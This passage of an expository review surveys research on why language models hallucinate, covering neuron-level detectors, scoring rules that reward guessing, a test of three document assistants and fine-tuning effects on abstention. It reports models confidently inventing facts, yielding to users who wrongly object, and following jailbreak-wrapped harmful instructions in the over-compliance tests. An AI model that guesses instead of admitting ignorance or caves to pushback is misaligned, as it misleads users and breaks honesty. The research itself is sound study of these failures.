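The models almost never used this signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Two answers were refusals, one was hedged, and the rest were direct assertions. The prompt asked who the person was and required a one-sentence answer, which may well have discouraged declining. But Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompt, declined in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, and differences in training are the most likely cause.

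Familiarity also did little to predict accuracy. The smallest Bielik model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones nearly as well as the largest. Yet under a strict grading rule, it gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient rule, the counts were 6 and 33. The small models typically identified the person correctly but then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Claude's error about Karpathy was similar, and a check for unfamiliar names would miss errors of this kind.

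### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of invention later, while the model was writing its answer. They studied individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which earlier experiments had linked to overriding documents with memory. Their main claim is that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is wrong.

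They began with quiz questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the actual answer, so that phrases such as "The answer is" would not blur the comparison. For each neuron j, the researchers measured its share of the layer's output:

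contribution = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the list of numbers that the whole layer adds, hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j, and the bars denote length. A logistic regression then learned to separate the answer words of wrong replies from everything else, including the answer words of correct replies. A penalty on the total size of the weights, λΣ|θⱼ|, forced most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons.

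The researchers tested the resulting detectors on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. In this table, the figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. The last column concerns things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Neurons used | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
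|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
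| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons beat the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by more than ten points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the detector did worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues still write that the advantage holds across all models and settings. The exception matters because an answer about something that doesn't exist is the clearest case of an answer with no facts to support it. For Mistral-7B, random neurons already reached 80.9% on these questions, so the selected neurons' 91.1% is less impressive than it looks.

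The detectors also worked on the corresponding base models without retraining, and instruction tuning had changed the selected neurons relatively little. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining. They link this to a mathematical argument by OpenAI researchers that pretraining itself leads to such errors.

### Over-compliance

Prediction doesn't show what the neurons do, so the researchers also multiplied their activity by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3. They suspected that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer for much the same reason that it gives in to a user who is wrong. They measured four kinds of compliance:

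- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- accepting false information in the context
- abandoning a correct answer after the user objects "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- following harmful instructions that come with a text designed to get around safety training

Compliance generally rose as the researchers turned the neurons up. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, compliance rose by roughly nine and seven points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady. With Gemma-3-4B, for example, agreement with the user's objections rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the network outside its normal range, the same problem Che and Li found with steering.

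One small group of neurons affects four very different tests, but its link to gap-filling is weaker than the name suggests, since none of the tests measures how often a model invents a fact it could have left out. Judging by the test with false information, turning the neurons down may make a model trust its memory more, which could make a document assistant worse because it is supposed to follow its documents. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

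### The re-test

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked in both models. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, the Gemma detector scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions, and the MedGemma results were slightly lower.

For prediction, most of the neurons the method selected are roughly interchangeable with neurons it left out. Across the three sets of questions, it selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons rise and fall together, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Refitting the detector on resampled data gave only moderately similar selections, and a different penalty, which spreads weight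 over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the same neurons at the top. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

The researchers then switched the selected neurons off, or doubled their activity, and measured the share of correct answers:

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
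| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers off | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues read this as support for a causal effect, because the drop from 49.6% to 47.2% was statistically significant and larger than the drop with random neurons. That reading seems too generous, because their significance test compared the selected neurons with no change, not with the random neurons. Switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's result by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the selected neurons' effect. And if the selected neurons cause wrong answers, one would expect more correct answers with them off, but both models gave slightly fewer.

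A fall in accuracy is still consistent with the over-compliance theory. A less compliant model might decline more often, and the judge in the re-test was set up to mark refusals as incorrect. Replacing a correct answer with "I don't know" would therefore lower the score, while replacing an invented one would leave it unchanged. The researchers would have needed to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately to distinguish extra refusals from extra wrong answers. They also didn't check whether switching the neurons off damaged the models' general abilities, which would be a simpler explanation for the drop.

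The re-test also differs from the original in ways that could matter. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly so that a model would still do well on TriviaQA with the neurons turned off, while Cavus and colleagues used a fixed strength. The re-test's sorting rules could count a question as a hallucination even if the model always declined to answer it, so the neurons it identified may partly reflect refusal. It did not repeat any of the four compliance tests.

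The detection result is now fairly solid, at least for short factual questions. Whether these particular neurons cause invented answers is less certain, because their activity may simply vary with that of a much larger group that is the actual cause. The over-compliance interpretation still rests on the original scaling experiments. A better test would keep the neurons' activity within its natural range, compare these neurons with the correlated ones that the method did not select, and include questions whose documents lack the answer.

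## Scoring rules that reward guessing, and a test of three document assistants

Gao and colleagues linked their neurons to a mathematical argument about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns only to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). One half of the paper explains why a model trained on error-free text will still produce plausible falsehoods. The other half covers the tests developers use to compare models, most of which reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

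"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of the birthday of Adam Kalai, its lead author. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors from error-free text

Training text contains many mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues assume the training text has no mistakes, to see which errors remain. Some models never make an error, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that only recites training documents word for word. But both are bad at predicting text in general, which is what pretraining rewards, so the proof is about models that predict well.

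The main step connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a test set in which half the statements come from true text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this set. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors that exist. Kalai and colleagues prove that

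error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in real text.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the low-probability statements must together have about as much probability as they have in real text. The few valid ones among them can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

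A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore identifies all the errors but misclassifies all the valid statements, a misclassification rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the rate expected from picking one of the 365 dates at random. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so a good model misclassifies few spellings and rarely writes a wrong one.

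The formula guarantees a minimum error rate only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining tends to make it small. A model that always writes "I don't know" has a large δ, because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training text, so the formula guarantees nothing about it. The proof allows for some admissions of ignorance in the training text, but a well-trained base model will make them about as rarely as people do.

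### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. The estimate uses s, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

It would be easy to conclude that the model forgets the facts it saw once. The reasoning is different, and goes back to a method of Alan Turing's for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample turned up only once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will not have been in the sample at all. Those unseen facts cause the errors, and the ones seen once are a way of counting them. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

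error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and δ at zero, the minimum is 18.9%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, because a smaller sample needs a bigger allowance for chance. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method of training that gets close to the minimum, so in this setting the estimate is nearly exact.

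In this artificial setting, the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, and the training examples resemble the questions that users will later ask. Capital cities appear often in training text, so the formula sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect most references to books and articles to appear several times too, on web pages, CVs and publication lists, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. These invented references don't contradict the formula, which only sets a minimum, but they do mean that rare facts explain only some of the errors.

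Kalai and colleagues also treat half-written sentences as less important than the Harlow example implies. They write that, statistically, producing one word at a time is no more significant for a model than for a human speaker. In their account, errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of text, however it generates the words. The two accounts are compatible because the proof gives a minimum for the total number of errors, while the sentence that begins "founded in" shows where one is likely to appear.

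The proof has a larger gap for assistants that work from documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, counts only false answers as hallucinations, so the theory doesn't cover an assistant that gives a correct founding year missing from the document.

The proof also doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Instruction tuning can move a language model partway towards this behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues say that developers' tests discourage further progress.

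### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model is certain to answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. Its expected score is 70 if it guesses on those 40, but only 60 if it answers "I don't know."

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost k points, and an abstention earn 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

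p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile if this is at least zero, the score for abstaining. Rearranging p − k + kp ≥ 0 gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, and so

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With k = 0, the threshold is 0, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making. With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. The first row of this table uses the 9% probability of "1987" from the Harlow example.

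| Chance of being right | Expected score, k = 0 | Expected score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | +0.09 | −3.55 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −1.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.75 |

In the 100-question test, the model that guesses gets 70 right but now loses 120 points for its 30 wrong answers, so it scores −50. The model that abstains still scores 60.

Giving partial credit for an abstention has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the model should answer when its probability p of being right is above t, and t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% therefore means a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the Nature version corrects. School exams have used both forms, and the American SAT once deducted marks for wrong answers.

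Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide an honest admission might score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact. Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by such scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

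To see how this could hold back an improvement, the Nature version tested a simple precaution on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The first figure in each cell is for the model alone, and the second is for the model with the precaution.

| Model | Accuracy | Score when errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
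| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution, while one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. A single model could then do well at every penalty by guessing when told that errors carry no penalty and abstaining when told that the penalty is high. They tried this with the same four models, which abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every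 question would have scored higher.

### Objections to the scoring argument

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* complains that the whole idea is old, and this is plainly correct for the penalty. In 1970, Chow derived the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind and call error penalties an established idea. They claim as their own only the proposal to state the penalty in the question and to change the tests that people already watch. That is a modest mathematical contribution, but the survey of benchmarks suggests that the field had mostly ignored the old idea.

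A more serious doubt is whether scoring causes much of the problem. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work he co-wrote, calls it "entirely theoretical". The derivation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that models guess because developers selected them by score. Neither paper makes the comparison that would show this, between versions of one model developed under two scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes, including errors in the training text, questions unlike any in it, and problems too hard to compute. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while the same company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly, which required no change to the scoring.

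Mohammadi's experiment also points to a more immediate cause of guessing, the instructions a model is given. Adding one instruction was enough to make Claude Haiku 4.5 hold back, whatever it had learned from benchmarks. Scoring therefore probably affects a model's default behavior more than its abilities.

The proposed remedy also has problems. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. He gave 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) short factual questions without documents. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When he added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the average rose to 91%.

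That apparent caution did not increase with the threshold. With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were reacting to the offered phrase and ignoring the stakes. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. On up to 40% of questions, a model made decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

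The models might have broken the rule because they misjudged how likely they were to be correct, so Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked only whether to give it. They then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. A model that followed the rule loosely would also score well below 1, but an average this close to 0 suggests that the models mostly ignored the threshold.

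Moon's models are much weaker than the four in the Nature test, which responded to the stated penalty. Larger models in other studies have also responded, but imperfectly. In one study that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure. The effect of the added line also resembles what Setiawan saw with a form that offered "abstain". A high abstention rate in either test could simply mean that the test made it easy to abstain.

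Another approach is to take the choice of whether to answer away from the model, as Joren and colleagues did with selective generation. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and used software to apply the threshold, so a stricter threshold always meant fewer answers. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But when he adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse than that line at 75%, so an operator would need known answers to questions much like those its users ask.

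Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. They also point out that, even with retrieval, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever a search fails to turn up a confident answer.

### Three assistants and 18 missing answers

Do Rosario and colleagues tested that situation on commercial products in August 2026. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and collected one web page for each. They loaded the pages into OpenAI's file search, Google's File Search and CustomGPT.ai, their own employer's product. These products used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

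For 18 of the questions, the page did not contain the answer. The researchers discovered this while checking the collection and kept the gaps, since a system that is supposed to answer from its documents should decline these questions. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 chances to answer without support. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product had written them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the answers.

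| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Missing-answer trials that the product answered | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |
| True answers among these | 6 of 12 | 33 of 53 | 6 of 9 |

When the products answered, they were almost equally accurate. A buyer who compared them on accuracy alone would choose Google's, the one that answered nearly every question its documents could not settle. Having documents affected the error rate far more than the choice of product did. GPT-5.4 without documents was wrong on about 56% of the questions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three products.

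Of the 74 unsupported answers, 29 (39%) were false, although only 2% to 3% of all the answers were wrong. The overall error rate is a very poor guide to how often unsupported answers are wrong, because only 18 questions in 1,000 had a gap. A company whose documents cover fewer of its users' questions would see more unsupported answers.

Some of the true answers may have had support in the collection. According to do Rosario and colleagues, no document there yields the 18 answers, but the failure they describe is that the page collected for each question did not state the fact. If one of the other 999 pages did, a product could have found it there. This might help explain why the unsupported answers were right more often than those GPT-5.4 gave without documents, which were correct in 34% of its attempts. Clues on the pages or differences between the models could also explain it, and with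 only 18 questions it could be luck.

#### What the penalty does to the ranking

The researchers scored the products with k = 4, so an answer is worth giving at 80% confidence. They did not tell the products about the rule, because they wanted to measure how each one behaves as sold. They also counted every answer to the 18 questions as wrong, including the true ones, which therefore cost 4 points instead of earning 1. These are the average scores per question at several penalties:

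| Penalty (threshold) | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50%) | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 2 (67%) | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
| 4 (80%) | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 (90%) | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's product moves ahead of Google's at every penalty, though at k = 4 the difference narrowly misses the study's standard for statistical significance. CustomGPT.ai comes last until the penalty reaches 9, when it overtakes Google's product.

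That last change depends on treating true answers as errors. Google's product gave 33 of them, and at k = 9 marking each one wrong instead of correct lowers its total by 10 points, or 0.11 per question over 3,000 answers. If the true answers counted as correct, Google would score about 0.70 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.67, and their order would stay the same at every penalty. OpenAI would still come first at k = 4. Penalising true answers makes sense for a strict documents-only assistant, but the threshold formula doesn't require it, because the formula depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

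#### Declining too much and too little

CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline questions when it had a page with the answer. It did so 289 times, in almost 10% of such trials, compared with only about 2% for OpenAI's product. Yet the two were indistinguishable on the 18 questions with gaps, of which CustomGPT.ai answered 3 and OpenAI's product 4.

In 258 of those 289 cases, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned no citations. The product seems to decline when its search finds nothing, which works well only if the search is good. Google's search attached passages to nearly every request, and the model answered from whatever it got. According to do Rosario and colleagues, these are two opposite policies for thin evidence, not defects in how the models write. On the other 982 questions, they recorded 70 wrong answers from Google's product and 64 from CustomGPT.ai. Nearly all of these came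 with retrieved passages attached, which fits Yeh and Li's results on distracting pages.

The products received different instructions, so it is hard to tell what caused their different policies. OpenAI's and Google's products received a message telling them to stick to the documents and giving them a phrase to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each question, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that its standing instructions had never included the clause about declining. They argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because the product without the instruction declined most often. That is a reasonable point, but the platform's other instructions and its search may also have made it decline more often.

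Google's result is more surprising because the model was allowed to decline but rarely did. Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behaviour to produce confident inventions about a firm's private documents, but they say clearly that they have not tested this. The Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues is some evidence against the simplest version of that prediction, because Gemini 3 Flash usually responded that it didn't know. The prompts and search systems were different, but Gemini may answer freely from memory when it has something to recall and decline more often when it doesn't. Answering from memory would still break a documents-only rule.

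Employees of one of the three vendors ran the test, chose the penalty and designed the measure on which their product did best. But they published their records so that others can recompute the scores, and their product came last on the main score. They used Google's smaller Flash model because of a daily limit on the larger one, which may have been better at declining to answer. The 54 trials are not independent observations, because they consist of only 18 questions, each asked three times. The difference between 3 or 4 questions and practically all 18 is still much too large to be due to sampling chance. The proportions of true answers are far less certain, because CustomGPT.ai's 6 out of 9 comes from just three questions.

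### Frontier models on penalised tests

The best-known current benchmark with a penalty is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Models answer factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without being given documents. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A second measure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It shows how often a model answers when it would have done better to decline.

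When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, although the current version of the benchmark omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The last column in this table can be calculated from the other two, to within a few points because of rounding.

| Model | Right answers | Net score | Wrong, out of responses that were not right |
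|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 13 | about 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | about 57% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*. Those for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from earlier editions of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in its edition but ranked third on the net score, behind two models that guessed less.

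Most of the progress in this table comes from models knowing more. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on more than half of the questions it did not get right. With 79% right and roughly 12% wrong, it would score about +31 with a penalty of 4 per wrong answer and about −29 with a penalty of 9, though a model that knew about such a penalty might abstain more.

Some other models guess much less often. Two versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 4%. The incentive argument would predict this drop from Gemini 3 Pro if Google had started to care about tests that penalise wrong answers, but much else changed between those models. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model is knowledgeable. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate,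 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question.

Developers' safety reports, known as system cards, describe the same trade-off. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, the model behind CustomGPT.ai in the August test. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, reports that on factual questions without documents, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra errors slightly outnumber the extra correct answers. Plain accuracy would rank Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5, while a penalty of 4 would put it clearly below.

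## Fine-tuning that teaches models to answer beyond what they know

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas benchmark scores affect the model indirectly, through the developers who read them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with written answers and adjust the weights until the model reproduces those answers. This can encourage guessing if the answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. This can also encourage guessing if "I don't know" earns no credit.

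### New facts in the example answers

Suppose a base model has no information about Harlow Instruments, and a training example gives 1987 as its founding year. Training on that example makes the model more likely to produce a year it had no basis for, and might teach it to do the same for other firms. Researchers had long suspected this effect when Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested for it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model of the time, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

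The researchers first tested which facts the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions without giving them any documents.

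The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts but answered the test questions less accurately. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8%.

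A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning every unknown fact in the training set where half the facts are unknown (U = 0.5) therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. Gekhman and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on unknown facts alone and tested it on questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. It answered 95.6% of them correctly when training was stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after full training. After equally long training on well-known facts, it still answered 98.4% correctly, so the length of training doesn't explain the loss.

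Accuracy also fell on types of questions that weren't in the training set. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are can worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without a basis. Another possibility is that the model gives the new answers to the wrong questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

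The researchers sharply reduced wrong answers by replacing the answer to every unknown fact in the half-unknown set with "I don't know". After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 34% of all the questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with 39% and 61% under the original labels. Joren and colleagues gained much less from a similar idea, perhaps because they relabelled only some of the examples with insufficient context.

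These results come from one model given no documents, so they are more relevant to guessing in general than to thin evidence. They still had some practical influence. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Rewards for right answers only

Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examines how this training affects a model's tendency to decline to answer.

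The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact or making it vague. One original problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, given that the rest average 35 7/17. The answer is 7. The altered version omits the starting point. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that the list had 18 numbers, although nothing in the problem supports this. It then worked out a solution consistent with that assumption and answered 37.

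The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% before the training to 8% after it. The other three models refused 1% or less of these problems after training.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. Each cell of this table shows the result for ordinary training first, then the result for the mixture. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems.

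| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on school arithmetic | Right on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

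The smallest model began to refuse often only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable, and making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect on any of the models.

Training on mathematics also raised refusals on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but refusals alone can't establish that, because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical. A model that refused nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would also have scored 99%. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty, so the training mixture presumably also taught the models to refuse some problems they could have solved.

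### Reasoning models and missing information

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they deleted everything before the final sentence. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistant models they were built on.

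The reasoning models often invented the missing context, as in the blackboard problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from its final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Both reasoning models in this comparison learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers raised abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then lowered it.

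The pattern was different for questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the case most like retrieving a thin document. Abstention on these questions had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

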